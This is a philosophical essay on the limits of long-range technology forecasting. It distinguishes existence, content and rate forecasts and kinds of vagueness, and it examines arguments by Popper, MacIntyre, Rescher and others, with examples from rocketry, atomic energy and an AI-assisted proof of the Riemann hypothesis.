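# Limits of knowledge in long-range technology forecasting, and the case for vague predictions

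## What a technology forecast claims, and the ways it can be vague

Technology forecasting means predicting which machines, materials and techniques people will invent, when, how well the inventions will work and how fast they will spread. *Persistent Forecasting of Disruptive Technologies* (2010), a review of forecasting methods by the US National Research Council, defines it in similar terms. The review traces the modern discipline to 1945, when a committee under Theodore von Karman surveyed the technology developed during the Second World War and suggested to the US Army Air Forces what to research next. The RAND Corporation, a research organisation that began by advising the Air Force, then developed the Delphi method, in which experts answer a questionnaire anonymously, read a summary of one another's answers and revise their own over several rounds. Private companies took up forecasting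 in earnest in the 1960s and 1970s.

Doubts about technology forecasting developed along with the field. In the 1967 RAND paper *The Future as an Object of Research*, the philosopher Nicholas Rescher argued that extending past trends fails for science almost on principle, because innovation involves "a sharp break with the consolidated experience of the past". Other philosophers, logicians and students of complex systems have given other arguments that nobody can know the future of technology in detail. Some people conclude that honest long-range predictions have to be vague. Whether that follows depends on what a forecaster is predicting and what "vague" means.

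### Existence, content and rate

Someone in 1900 trying to foresee satellite navigation, for example, which phones use to show their location on a map, could have made three quite different predictions.

- An existence forecast is a prediction that something able to do a given job will exist, without any account of how it will work. "By 2000 a traveller will be able to carry a device that shows where they are, anywhere on Earth."
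- A content forecast is a prediction of what a future discovery or invention will consist of. "The device will pick up radio signals from clocks in orbit and work out its position from their arrival times."
- A rate forecast is a prediction of how fast a measured quantity will change. "The error in a navigator's estimate of position will halve every fifteen years."

A forecaster can have good grounds for one kind of forecast but not for another. Moore's law, the best-known rate forecast, extends the past improvement of computer chips into the future, and people have used it without knowing how engineers would achieve the next step. Rescher makes a similar point about fashions, in which he includes scientific and intellectual ones. We can be sure that they will change, and we know a good deal about why, but we know little about what the next one will be.

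Forecasters do not always make clear which kind of forecast they intend. Kott and Perconti (2018), in *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon*, graded 1990s predictions about the weapons and equipment of 2020. They found that a forecaster might mean a component, a complete system, or a capability that "some, possibly unspecified, system" would provide. Only a forecast of a capability is a pure existence forecast.

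### Four things people call vague

People usually call a prediction vague when it leaves open much of what would make it true. At least four different features fit that description, and they can be faults or virtues.

Philosophers of language mostly reserve "vague" for terms with borderline cases, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's article *Vagueness*. A man 1.8 metres tall is neither clearly tall nor clearly not tall, and measuring him again will not settle the question. "Human-level AI" is vaguer still. Tallness depends on height alone, whereas "intelligent", an example in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, also leaves open which qualities matter and how to combine them. Two people could agree on every fact about a program that outdoes every mathematician but could not run a restaurant kitchen, and still disagree about whether "human-level AI" has arrived. Charles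 Sanders Peirce, the American philosopher who defined "vague" for a dictionary in 1902, attributed the problem to the speaker's habits of language, which leave it undecided whether such a case counts.

One prediction in Kott and Perconti's study was that a tank, gun or mortar would operate unmanned. Of the eight army scientists who graded it, six marked it entirely true, one gave it 0.7 and one gave it zero. Kott and Perconti warn that the original forecasters had often written so loosely that the graders had to guess at the details, and that different graders may have guessed differently.

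A word is ambiguous when it has two separate meanings. A British forecaster in 1950 who promised a machine capable of a billion sums a second might have meant a thousand million or, in the older British usage, a million million, and could have said which if asked. Asking does not settle a borderline case of a vague word, because the speaker has no more precise meaning in mind.

A forecast can also be general, meaning that it uses a broad category where narrower ones are available. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's article on ambiguity classes "uncle" as unspecified rather than ambiguous, although the word covers both mothers' brothers and fathers' brothers. A viewer who has forgotten the number of the weather channel can say that it is "forty-something". "Some machine will do this" is general in the same way, since many different machines would make it true. A general term can still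 be sharp. "Prime number" covers infinitely many numbers but has no borderline cases.

Finally, a forecast can be imprecise, which means it gives a wide range instead of a single value, such as "between 2030 and 2070" or "a probability of 10 to 60 percent". (Whether anyone should state a range of probabilities is a separate dispute.) The range may show how unsure the forecaster is, but its meaning is exact, so the first forecast would be wrong if the technology arrived in 2071.

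A judge looking back can settle a general or imprecise forecast as definitively as a detailed one if its terms are well defined. If the terms have borderline cases or double meanings, the judge can't do this, and the forecaster has more room to claim success afterwards. Kott and Perconti left "growing role of information" out of their study because it was too vague to assess. The case for vague prediction is mostly a case for generality and imprecision, and gives little support to borderline cases or ambiguity. These kinds of vagueness can't be fully separated, though, because people who describe new things in old words produce borderline cases without meaning to. In 1900, for example, a "computer" was a person who did calculations for a living.

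### Epistemic incompleteness, and how it differs from chance

The arguments for vagueness start from what can be called epistemic incompleteness, which means that a forecaster lacks not only facts but also some of the concepts, questions or possibilities that a full forecast would need. This incompleteness has three layers, and the imaginary forecaster of 1900 lacked something at each.

The first layer consists of missing facts. In 1900 nobody knew whether a radio signal could cross the Atlantic, but anyone could ask the question. Guglielmo Marconi reported the next year that one had.

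Missing concepts are harder to deal with. Clocks on navigation satellites gain about 38 millionths of a second a day on clocks at ground level, and engineers correct for this using Einstein's theories of relativity, which date from 1905 and 1915. A forecaster in 1900 could not have included the correction or even listed it as an open question.

The third layer consists of missing possibilities, which are outcomes that nobody has thought to list, even though the words to describe them may already exist. Banks now use signals from navigation satellites to time their transactions. Someone in 1900 knew about banks, clocks and radio signals, but would hardly have expected banks to use a navigation aid. Missing possibilities do not by themselves favour either optimism or scepticism about a technology, because forecasters overlook obstacles as well as routes to success. *Transformative AGI by 2043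 is <1% likely* (2023), a paper sceptical of rapid progress in AI, gives examples of overlooked obstacles, including failed predictions of self-driving cars from 1958 and 2016.

Some forecasting researchers regard this condition as permanent. In *Anticipatory Methods for the Emergence of Radically New Technologies*, van Veen and Ortt (2026) treat uncertainty as a defining attribute of such technologies that changes as they develop, rather than a temporary gap in knowledge. They argue that forecasting suits only cases where the uncertainty is mainly "epistemic", which usually means that further inquiry could reduce it. This corresponds roughly to the first layer, missing facts. They consider exploring several plausible futures side by side useful in every case.

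Epistemic incompleteness differs from chance in that we lack a full list of possible outcomes (the possibility space, in the language of probability). It is more like having to bet on the contents of a sealed crate from a country one has never heard of. Before someone throws a fair die, nobody can say which face will come up, but we know that there are six outcomes, that each has a probability of one sixth, and that about 100 of 600 throws will be sixes. If the die has already landed under a cup, we still assign a probability of one sixth to a six, but now we are simply ignorant of a fact that we could learn by lifting the cup.

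Chance also affects technology. Rescher uses "chance" to mean small causes with disproportionately large effects, such as the assassination of a key political figure, and he thinks it plays a larger role in scientific discovery than in population change. Chance limits what he calls specific prediction, but a forecaster can still say in general terms that an event of that type is possible.

### Credence, calibration and the Brier score

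A forecaster's credence is their degree of confidence in a claim, on a scale from 0 to 1. Credences are well calibrated if they match how often the claims turn out to be true, so that about seven in ten claims held with credence 0.7 are true. A single outcome provides almost no evidence about calibration, so checking it requires many forecasts. This is difficult when each one takes thirty years to resolve.

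The Brier score is a common measure of accuracy. For each claim, take the difference between the credence and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it did not), square it, and average the results. Zero is perfect and lower is better. Suppose a forecaster gives 0.7 to each of ten claims and seven come true:

(7 × (0.7 − 1)² + 3 × (0.7 − 0)²) / 10 = (0.63 + 1.47) / 10 = 0.21

With 0.95 on all ten, the same forecaster would have scored about 0.27. Answering 0.5 every time scores 0.25, so overconfidence can produce a worse score than admitting to having no idea. The score can be calculated only if each outcome is recorded as 0 or 1, which may never be possible for a forecast full of borderline terms. Scores are also comparable only between people who answered the same questions, since anyone can do well by choosing easy ones.

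### One forecast at three levels of detail

Imagine a forecaster in 2020 who is thinking about artificial intelligence and mathematics, and who could word a prediction in any of these ways:

1. AI will help mathematicians.
2. AI will prove a famous open conjecture by 2030.
3. AI will prove the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026.

All three predictions came true. The Riemann hypothesis, a statement from 1859 about how the prime numbers are distributed, was for a long time perhaps the most famous open problem in mathematics. Euronews' *AI just cracked the biggest maths problem* (2026), a 23 November news report, credits the solution to Claude, a model built by Anthropic. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic who had worked with Claude, released the proof on 20 November as 17 million lines of code for Lean, a program that checks proofs mechanically. A day later, the communities behind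 Lean and its main mathematics library, Mathlib, certified the proof as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), after several independent checking programs had accepted it.

Shortly before, the third prediction had looked unlikely to come true. Howlett, in *No, Anthropic's AI didn't just solve math's hardest problem*, reported in *Scientific American* on 12 August that Claude had made progress on a related problem but had not proved the hypothesis, and Anthropic reported the same failure. The prediction was far less likely in 2020. Suppose the forecaster had been certain then that AI would prove the hypothesis before 2100, but had no idea when. If every month in those eighty years was equally likely, each had about one chance in 960. Someone who picked November 2026 would have been right without having a good reason to expect it.

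The three wordings differ mainly in definiteness, meaning how much each rules out, but they are also vague in other ways. "Help" covers so much that the first was arguably true already in 2020. "Famous" has borderline cases, which a forecaster could remove by writing "one of the Millennium Prize Problems", the seven that the Clay Mathematics Institute selected in 2000. That wording would be just as general and much easier to judge. Even the third wording is vague in the words "AI will prove". Euronews' headline credits AI, while *Man claims to have solved a Holy Grail of math problems with AI* (Golden, 2026), an Associated Press story about the same event, credits a man who used AI as a tool. Alpöge's own account falls somewhere between: "this time Claude far outpaced me near the finish line".

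All three are existence forecasts. A forecaster could have made any of them without any idea how the proof would go, and even afterwards the proof's content was slow to become clear. Golden quotes Alex Kontorovich, a mathematician at Rutgers University, who accepted that the hypothesis had been solved but answered "Not yet" when asked, in effect, whether he understood the proof.

Defenders of vagueness recommend predictions like the second wording, which is less definite but has more of what Rescher calls security, a better chance of being true on the evidence. They argue that nobody can foresee the distant future of technology in detail, because it depends on knowledge, concepts and uses that do not yet exist. They conclude that honest long-range predictions must be general about what will happen and imprecise about when, and that people who make confident, detailed forecasts about AI, whether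 hopeful, fearful or dismissive, claim more than anyone can know.

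## The argument that future knowledge cannot be known in advance

The philosopher of science Karl Popper gave the best-known argument of this kind, though his target was historicism rather than technology forecasting. He used the term for the view that the social sciences should predict the course of history by finding its laws, patterns or rhythms. Marxism was his main example. In the preface to *The Poverty of Historicism*, published as a book in 1957, he admitted that his earlier criticisms had shown only that historicism was a poor method, but he thought he could now refute it "for strictly logical reasons".

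If the argument is sound, it is a bigger problem for technology forecasters than for historians, because new technology depends on new knowledge more directly than wars or elections do.

### Popper's five steps

The philosopher Richard McDonough (2021), in *Popper's Argument against Spengler's "Historicism"*, goes through the argument line by line. In slightly shortened form, it runs:

1. The growth of human knowledge strongly influences the course of history.
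2. Nobody can predict, by rational or scientific methods, how scientific knowledge will grow.
3. Therefore nobody can predict the future course of history.
4. Therefore there can be no "theoretical history" that predicts societies as theoretical physics predicts matter.
5. Therefore historicism aims at something impossible, and it collapses.

The argument depends mostly on step two. Popper defended it by saying that if human knowledge grows at all, "we cannot anticipate today what we shall know only tomorrow". *Can we predict the future course of history?*, a blog post about the book, uses the internet as an example. If someone in 1957 had a clear idea of the internet and how it would work, that idea would already have been part of the knowledge of 1957, so they would not have been predicting a future discovery.

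Popper found this argument convincing but granted that it was not a logical proof. He claimed to have proved elsewhere that no scientific predictor can predict its own future results. He concluded only that nobody can predict history to the extent that growing knowledge may influence it. Economists can still predict that certain developments will take place under certain conditions, and can test their theories that way. McDonough gives the example of an economist who predicts that particular tax cuts will produce growth of 2 to 3 percent over the next twelve months, barring catastrophes. Popper accepted predictions of this kind but objected to predictions that one whole epoch must give way to another.

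Mises Institute's *Friday Philosophy* distinguishes "if you want A, do B" from "A will happen". Engineers routinely make conditional predictions. For example, airliners could run on electricity if a battery held as much usable energy per kilogram as jet fuel. Popper's argument does not apply to that statement, but the statement also gives no basis for forecasting whether such a battery will be developed.

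The sociologist Eric Dunning points out in *In Defense of Developmental Sociology* that step one is an empirical claim, so the argument cannot rest on strict logic alone. A crude Marxist who thinks that ideas merely reflect economic conditions could deny step one without contradicting himself. McDonough notes that step one concerns human knowledge in general, while step two concerns only scientific knowledge. He uses this difference to defend Oswald Spengler against the argument. Spengler, who wrote *The Decline of the West*, claimed an intuitive sense of a culture's destiny and never pretended that it was science.

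Neither criticism helps technology forecasters much. Hardly anyone would deny that the technology of 2100 depends on what people learn before then. Some of what they learn will be practical skill rather than science. Thomas Newcomen's steam engines, for example, were pumping water out of mines more than a century before anyone had a theory of heat engines. But Popper's reason for step two also applies to skills, since a skill we already had would not be a future skill.

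### What the definition of future knowledge can prove

The philosopher David Gordon raises a more damaging objection in Mises Wire's *Popper and the Course of History*. He argues that step two is true only because of how Popper uses the term "future knowledge." K(now) is everything that people now accept as part of science, mathematics and other disciplines, and K(later) is everything they will accept in a hundred years. The two overlap a great deal, since our descendants will presumably still know that lead is denser than water. Popper's "future knowledge" is whatever belongs to K(later) but not to K(now). We know none of it because the definition leaves out everything we know. The definition does not show that any particular item is future knowledge, or even that any future knowledge exists.

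Gordon compares this argument to a professor telling a class that they will get some exam questions wrong because nobody can know an answer they don't know. The professor's reason is true, but a student who has learned the whole syllabus can still answer every question correctly.

Popper's defenders can reply that people have always learned things nobody anticipated, and surely will continue to. Gordon agrees, and says he would bet on it. But this is an inference from experience, and it supports only the general claim that some important discoveries will surprise us. To show that a particular invention is unforeseeable, one would have to examine that invention and what people already know about it.

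People can also have good reasons to believe something they do not yet know. In 2020 nobody knew whether the Riemann hypothesis was true, but most mathematicians believed it, partly because computers had checked trillions of cases. A mathematician who predicted that people would one day know it to be true was forecasting a piece of future knowledge. Popper's argument rules out her having known it in 2020, but not her having a credence of 0.9. Forecasters work with credences anyway, so the strict conclusion of step two restricts them less than it seems to.

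She could not have supplied the proof. That inability is a better place to look for a limit, and the versions of the argument that concern concepts are based on it.

### From unforeseen discoveries to an unforeseeable future

Even if step two is true and important discoveries will take us by surprise, step three follows only with the extra assumption that the surprises will affect whatever we are trying to predict. As Gordon remarks, Popper's argument might show that we cannot know all the important developments of the future, yet leave us able to know some of them. An insurance company, for example, can estimate how many of its customers will die next year without knowing which ones.

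Gordon mentions that followers of Popper have an obvious rejoinder but doesn't state it. Presumably it is that unforeseen knowledge could make any prediction wrong. McDonough illustrates the danger with Thomas Malthus, who argued in 1798 that population would outrun the food supply. Malthus reasoned from the best knowledge of his day and could not have known what later generations would learn about farming and birth control.

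The example supports Popper less than it appears to, because Malthus was answering people who had predicted the opposite. One of them, the Marquis de Condorcet, had written a few years earlier that a small piece of land would come to feed many more people, and that people would learn to limit their numbers. Condorcet had no idea of synthetic fertiliser or the contraceptive pill, but he described the means only in general terms and was right about the result. Malthus went wrong because he treated the farming methods he could describe as nearly all there would ever be. Unforeseen knowledge therefore proved Malthus wrong but Condorcet right, although they made their predictions at about the same time and from much the same evidence.

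Several critics have attacked the move to step three by looking for something predictable in how knowledge affects events. Herbert Marcuse, reviewing Popper's book in *Partisan Review* (1959), argued that scientific knowledge changes history only once society accepts it, which happens when it matches what the society needs and is able to use. Those needs and abilities show up as observable trends. Hero of Alexandria, for instance, described a ball spun by jets of steam in the first century AD, but no industry came of it. Marcuse's point helps with predicting which inventions will spread, but is less helpful for predicting which inventions will be made.

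Dunning distinguishes the forms of knowledge from its contents. The nineteenth-century sociologist Auguste Comte had a theory about the forms, in which human thought passes from religious explanation through abstract philosophy to science. If such a theory were correct, it would let us predict something about future knowledge without predicting any particular discovery, and Popper's argument would apply only to the discoveries. Dunning adds that Popper allowed for trends, as opposed to laws. Forecasters can extend a trend in the growth of knowledge if they have reason to think the conditions behind it will last. This is roughly how rate forecasts work. People who used Moore's law were relying on chip makers' efforts and demand for chips to continue.

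*Can We Predict Human Behaviour?*, one side of an online dispute with Brett Hall, a follower of Popper, predicts that Hall will either rebut the post or publicly change his mind, because that is what followers of Popper do. A little new knowledge will come into existence before he responds, but the prediction is safe because that knowledge has little bearing on it.

Others try to protect predictions with a condition. Macdonald (1995), in *The Grounds for Anti-Historicism*, describes how the philosopher G. A. Cohen defended Marx's claim that societies tend to develop their productive powers. Cohen limited the claim to normal conditions, so a meteor that wiped out humanity would not refute it. Technology forecasters often add similar conditions, such as "barring a world war". But they cannot exclude surprising discoveries in the same way, because these are normal in the history of technology,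 and a forecaster who treats each one as an exception can never be proved wrong. Macdonald also points to a 1975 defence of social prediction by Margaret Gilbert and Fred Berger that depends on which type of future knowledge is involved, and this seems to be the right question. A forecast of how many people will need hearing aids in 2050 depends much less on new knowledge than a forecast of what the hearing aids will contain.

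Philosophers still disagree about how much of Popper's argument survives. In 1978 Peter Urbach asked in the title of an article whether any of Popper's arguments against historicism was valid. Rosenberg (1993), in *Scientific innovation and the limits of social scientific prediction*, treats innovation as a limit on what social scientists can predict, which is a more modest conclusion than step three and easier to defend. This limit matters to him because he shares the logical positivists' view that a claim to scientific knowledge has to pass predictive tests. Lagerspetz (2004), in *Predictability and the growth of knowledge*, reconstructs the argument and defends it against some of its critics, but finds that it itself rests on a weak form of historicism. The historicism may come from step one, which is a general statement about what drives history. The argument applies to the future only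 if that statement remains true, so Popper has to predict at least that it will.

### The wheel and the field equations

Alasdair MacIntyre's version, in his 1981 book *After Virtue*, is narrower and much harder to refute. He imagines a conversation in the Old Stone Age in which one person predicts that somebody will invent the wheel within ten years. The other asks what a wheel is. The first explains that it will have a rim, a hub, spokes and perhaps an axle, and then realises that nobody else will invent the wheel, because he has just invented it by describing it.

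Laid out in steps, the reasoning is:

1. To predict an invention, one must say what people will invent.
2. If the invention consists essentially in working out a radically new concept, then saying what it is means stating that concept.
3. Anyone who can state the concept has already worked it out.
4. So the invention no longer lies in the future, and the statement was not a prediction of it.

Gordon's objection does not apply to MacIntyre's argument. MacIntyre argues that one class of inventions, conceptual innovations, cannot be predicted because describing one in advance already amounts to inventing it. This does not rely on defining future knowledge as whatever we lack.

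The philosopher of science Veli Virmajoki applies the same reasoning to physics in *The Hard Problem of Future of Science*, a University of Turku paper. Suppose someone in 1901 had predicted that physicists would formulate general relativity. To say exactly which theory she meant, she would have needed Einstein's field equations, which relate the curvature of space and time to the matter and energy in it. If she had already known them, nobody would have needed to formulate them in 1915.

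The weak point is the second step. A forecaster can describe an invention by what it does as well as by what it is. MacIntyre's Stone Age prophet could have predicted that somebody would find a way for one person to move a load that then took ten. His companion would have understood this without either of them inventing the wheel. In 1901, astronomers knew that Mercury's orbit was turning by about 43 seconds of arc per century more than Newton's theory allowed. Anyone could have predicted, without knowing about curved space-time, that a better theory of gravity would account for the difference. That prediction would have come true in 1915.

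This is the distinction between existence forecasts and content forecasts. MacIntyre's argument applies to content.

Television is an example of a successful existence forecast. Gordon mentions, as a reply to Popper that others have made, that people foresaw television at the start of the twentieth century without understanding how to make a set. As early as 1878, when the telephone was two years old, the magazine *Punch* printed a cartoon by George du Maurier of a couple in London talking to their daughter in Ceylon and watching her on a wide screen over the fireplace. Du Maurier needed no new concept to imagine pictures travelling as voices already did.

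*The structure of invention* (Arthur, 2007) helps explain why this is possible. It describes invention as linking a purpose to an effect that can serve it. It says the process may begin with the purpose, when existing methods are unsatisfactory and somebody has to look for a new principle. Forecasters can then describe the job before the invention exists. When the effect comes first, they have no such purpose to guide them. Wilhelm Röntgen was not trying to see inside the human body when he discovered X-rays in 1895, and a forecaster in 1890 would have had little reason to expect that doctors would soon photograph bones in living patients.

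A second weakness is that thinking of an invention is often easier than making it work. MacIntyre's argument covers only inventions that consist essentially in a new concept, but much technology consists mainly in getting a familiar concept to work. Leonardo da Vinci drew a flying machine lifted by a turning screw four centuries before anyone could fly a helicopter. Even the wheel is a doubtful example of a new concept, because people had surely watched round things roll, and the hard part of making a wheel is fitting an axle that lets it turn freely without wobbling.

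Concepts also develop in stages. In 1870 the mathematician William Kingdon Clifford suggested that the motion of matter might be a variation in the curvature of space. He had no equations and did not include time, so he did not anticipate general relativity in any detail. But someone who had read Clifford would have found the idea of general relativity at least partly intelligible in 1901. "Radically new" is vague in the strict sense that it has borderline cases, so MacIntyre's conclusion about a given innovation is only as firm as the claim that the innovation is clearly radically new.

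### Believing the prediction

The philosopher Maurice Finocchiaro proposed a related argument in 1973 that applies even if we have all the concepts we need. Virmajoki restates it in *Unpredicatibility of the Future of Science. Against the Received Wisdom* (University of Turku, 2023). Suppose a theory T implies that scientists will discover a surprising fact D. If we do not already believe D, we do not have enough justification for T. Once somebody discovers D, we may come to believe T because of it, but by then it is too late to predict D.

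This is partly right, because if T implies D, then T cannot be more probable than D. A physicist who gives D a credence of 0.1 must give T at most 0.1, so she cannot consistently be confident in the theory and dismiss its consequence.

But she can restore consistency in either direction. If T has done well in other tests, she can raise her credence in D. Urbain Le Verrier did this in 1846, when he used Newton's theory and irregularities in the motion of Uranus to work out where an unknown planet must be, and Johann Galle found Neptune within a degree of that place. Le Verrier had good reason to trust Newton's theory before the discovery. Finocchiaro's argument therefore succeeds only where the surprising discovery would be the main evidence for the theory that predicts it. Speculative theories are often in that position, and so are many long-range forecasts, which rest on bold accounts of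 how technology develops that only the outcome could confirm.

### Questions that nobody can ask yet

Nicholas Rescher's doubts about extrapolation go back to the 1960s. In *The problem of future knowledge* (Rescher, 2012), he extends the argument, claiming that we cannot tell how future scientists will answer our questions, or even what questions they will ask.

Each answer raises new questions, many of which depend on concepts that came with the answer. Ancient smiths knew a great deal about swords, but they lacked the concepts needed to ask whether a sword contains carbon or conducts electricity. Rescher adds that they could not have understood the half-life of californium even if someone had told them about it.

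He also describes how Louis Pasteur, while studying chicken cholera, accidentally gave some birds a weakened culture. They fell ill but recovered, and they stayed healthy when he later injected them with a fresh culture that would have killed an ordinary chicken. Much of the later work on vaccines grew out of this question, which Pasteur had not planned to study.

Mathematics provides a cleaner test, because mathematicians write their questions down. In 1900 David Hilbert listed 23 problems for the coming century. They included the Riemann hypothesis, which mathematicians were still trying to resolve 126 years later, so Rescher goes too far if he means that we can foresee none of the questions of future science. But Hilbert could not have listed the question of whether P equals NP, which asks, roughly, whether a computer can quickly solve every problem whose solutions it can quickly check.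 Mathematicians formulated that question in 1971, using a theory of computation that dates from the 1930s.

Hilbert's tenth problem falls in between. In 1900 Hilbert asked for a procedure that would decide whether any given equation of a certain type has a solution in whole numbers. In 1970 Yuri Matiyasevich completed a proof that no such procedure exists. Hilbert could pose the problem, but nobody could have proved that answer, or even stated it precisely, until Alan Turing and others had worked out what a procedure is.

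Rescher's claim is best read as being about the whole scientific agenda. We can already ask some of the questions that will occupy scientists in 2100, but we cannot tell what share of the total they make up. In his comparison, geologists can estimate how much oil remains undiscovered because they know the size of the Earth, but nobody knows how much there is to know. Even so, he sees no inherent problem in predicting that scientists will make a certain discovery, as long as the forecaster does not try to say what it will be like. In his view, less detailed predictions are more secure.

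### Virmajoki's replies

Virmajoki's interest in the argument is practical. People who fund research have to decide which programmes are worth pursuing, and they seem to have no basis for choosing if nobody can say anything about the future of science. In his 2023 post, he makes three replies to Popper, MacIntyre and Finocchiaro.

The arguments that future knowledge cannot be known in advance all assume that scientific knowledge will change fairly radically. If present theories were secure, the problem would be much smaller. Virmajoki says that we do not know how much science will change, and that we should map what would follow from different assumptions. In *Future of Science. How to Build and Assess Scenarios?* (University of Turku), he compares Thomas Kuhn, who thought that scientific revolutions replace one way of seeing the world with another, with structural realists, who hold that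 the mathematical core of a successful theory survives in its successor. Newton's equations survived Einstein in this sense, since they remain an excellent approximation for slow objects in weak gravity.

This is a fair but limited reply to Popper. Radical change is an assumption, but the history of science supports it well enough that assuming the opposite would be reckless for a forecaster. The comparison with structural realism is more useful because it gives forecasters some idea of which parts of present knowledge they can rely on.

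Virmajoki also objects to the arguments' assumption that the exact results of future research are the most important thing to know about it. Governments pay for large fusion experiments without knowing whether fusion power will ever be commercially useful, but they can estimate the chance that the experiments will settle the matter. This objection seems to deserve more weight than his others, because it identifies a kind of forecast that Popper's and MacIntyre's arguments do not rule out. One can predict that a question will have an answer by a certain date without predicting the answer. Before the Large Hadron Collider began operating, physicists could say with some confidence that it would either find the Higgs boson in its standard form or rule it out. Such forecasts are possible only for questions that people can already ask, so Rescher's point still limits them.

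His remaining reply is that predicting particular events is the wrong goal, because events depend on accident, context and individual choices. He thinks people who study the future would do better to describe the contexts in which events might happen, to understand the consequences of decisions and challenge conventional thinking. This may be good advice, but it does not answer the argument, because here he accepts that we cannot predict discoveries.

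### Rockets, atoms and known physical law

If parts of present knowledge will last, a forecaster can try to work out what they permit. The engineer K. Eric Drexler defended this approach in his 1986 book *Engines of Creation*, which predicted machines that would build things molecule by molecule. Drexler accepted that nobody can predict the content of new scientific knowledge. He thought that engineering was different, because engineers can design a device and calculate how it would behave before anyone has the tools to build it. His reasoning goes roughly like this:

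1. Physicists have tested certain laws so thoroughly, under certain conditions, that later discoveries are unlikely to overturn them there.
2. A designer can use those laws to show that a device of a given kind would work, leaving wide margins for whatever the calculation misses.
3. So devices at least that capable are physically possible, whatever scientists discover later.

New knowledge may reveal better designs, but the conservative one will still work, so it sets a lower limit on what technology could eventually do.

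Konstantin Tsiolkovsky, a Russian schoolteacher, had done something very similar for space travel. In 1903 he published an equation for the speed that a rocket can gain:

speed gained = exhaust speed × ln (mass at launch / mass when the fuel is gone)

Here ln is the natural logarithm. Reaching orbit takes about 9.4 kilometres per second, including losses to gravity and air resistance. The gases from a simple gunpowder rocket leave at roughly 1 kilometre per second, so the rocket would have to weigh e^9.4, or about 12,000, times as much at launch as when empty, which is unworkable. Burning hydrogen with oxygen gives an exhaust speed of around 4.5 kilometres per second, which lowers the ratio to e^(9.4/4.5), or about 8, which is difficult but feasible. Tsiolkovsky proposed liquid hydrogen and liquid oxygen as fuel before anyone had flown a liquid-fuelled rocket.

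This was a good content forecast. Robert Goddard flew the first liquid-fuelled rocket in 1926, and the Soviet Union put Sputnik into orbit in 1957 on a rocket that burned kerosene. Hydrogen-fuelled rockets followed a few years later. The forecast does not contradict MacIntyre's argument, because Tsiolkovsky was not predicting a conceptual innovation. He had Newton's mechanics, and James Dewar had liquefied hydrogen in 1898. To the extent that the space rocket required a new concept, Tsiolkovsky supplied it himself, as the Stone Age prophet did with the wheel. The rocket still had to be built, which took 54 years, and he could not have used his equation to predict how long that would take.

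Drexler's argument has the same limitation. We can know that a device is physically possible without knowing when anyone will build it, or whether anyone will want to. The second step can also fail if the calculation leaves out something important. The chemist Richard Smalley argued that Drexler's molecular machines would not work as described, because the "fingers" needed to place individual atoms would be too fat and too sticky. The two men agreed about the basic laws of physics but disagreed about what those laws allow in a case much more complicated than Tsiolkovsky's rocket.

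An upper limit based on present knowledge can be too low, as happened with atomic energy. Frederick Soddy, a chemist who had helped to explain radioactivity, speculated about atomic bombs in his book *Science and Life*. According to Rescher, Robert Millikan, who had won a Nobel Prize in physics, replied that further study had made it "highly improbable" that there was any appreciable amount of subatomic energy to tap. The United States dropped two atomic bombs in 1945. Rescher dates Soddy's book to 1950, but it came out in 1920, and Millikan was writing around 1930.

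Soddy knew from measurements of radium that atoms contain enormous amounts of energy, but he did not know how to release it on demand. The eventual method used neutrons, which James Chadwick discovered in 1932, to split uranium, a process Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann detected in 1938. Soddy knew of neither discovery when he forecast that a method would exist, yet he was right. Millikan was wrong to deny it because his denial in effect ruled out every possible method, including those that depended on a particle nobody had yet found.

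In general, one working method is enough to show that something is possible, but showing that it is impossible requires ruling out every method, known and unknown. Sometimes a physical law does this. We can be confident that nobody will build a perpetual motion machine because conservation of energy applies to every design, including those nobody has thought of. Without such a law, "it will never happen" is a claim about all future knowledge, and Popper's argument counts against it as much as against any detailed prophecy. Optimists can still be wrong, since many things that no known law forbids will never exist because they are too expensive or nobody wants them.

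### Which forecasts the argument blocks

In its strictest form, the argument rules out forecasting the content of conceptual innovations. If describing a discovery requires a concept that nobody has yet, nobody can describe it in advance, and a forecaster who claims to do so is either wrong or has just made the discovery. If such innovations continue, the argument also rules out any complete description of the technology of a distant year. They very likely will continue, but this is an inference from experience rather than a logical necessity.

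The argument allows content forecasts, like Tsiolkovsky's, that use concepts people already have. It also allows existence forecasts, but only if people can already describe the job the technology would do. A forecaster in 1900 could have predicted a machine for seeing distant events, but not a spam filter, because nobody had the problem it solves.

The argument also allows forecasts of rates, though they have less support than their users might like. Someone can extend a trend in the cost of a technology without describing the discoveries that will keep it going, but without that description she cannot check that the discoveries are coming. She has to rely on the trend's past and on whatever she knows about its causes.

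An existence or rate forecast may still be bad even if Popper and MacIntyre's argument does not rule it out. The argument shows that certain predictions are impossible, but it provides no evidence for the rest. Many inventions that Victorians imagined never appeared, though they were as coherent as du Maurier's screen over the fireplace.

The logic also applies however far ahead the forecaster is looking. Popper wrote of what we shall know only "tomorrow", and neither a forecast for next year nor one for 2100 can contain a concept that is still unknown. Next year's forecast is safer because fewer conceptual innovations will have reached the market by then. If long-range predictions ought to be vaguer than short-range ones, it is because such innovations accumulate, and their rate is an empirical matter that differs between technologies. Bridges in 2050 will probably look familiar to today's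 engineers, but it would be rash to assume the same of computers.

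## Predictors that are part of what they predict, or less able than it

Popper's and MacIntyre's arguments rely on the fact that some knowledge doesn't exist yet. According to other arguments, a forecaster with all the knowledge and computing power she wants can still fail, because she is part of the world she is predicting.

In 1814 Pierre-Simon Laplace imagined an intellect that knew the position of everything in nature and all the forces at work. If the laws of nature are deterministic, meaning the complete state of the universe at one time fixes its state at every later time, this intellect could calculate the entire future. In *Determinism and the Paradox of Predictability*, Rummens and Cuypers (2009) distinguish two kinds of predictability. External predictability means that an observer outside the universe could predict everything in it. Embedded predictability means that some part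 of the universe, such as a person or a computer, could do so. They argue that determinism guarantees external predictability but not embedded predictability.

### A machine that does the opposite

Ismael (2019), in *Determinism, Counterpredictive Devices, and the Impossibility of Laplacean Intelligences*, describes a box with a green light and a red light. If someone enters the prediction that the box will flash green, it flashes red, and vice versa. Let P be the prediction and A the color it flashes, with 0 for green and 1 for red.

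1. At 11:00 the predictor must enter P, which is either 0 or 1.
2. At noon the box flashes the other colour, so A = 1 − P.
3. The prediction is correct only if P = A.
4. A correct prediction therefore requires P = 1 − P, so P would have to be ½.

The box has no such setting. More information about the wiring would not help, because the predictor already knows exactly how the box works.

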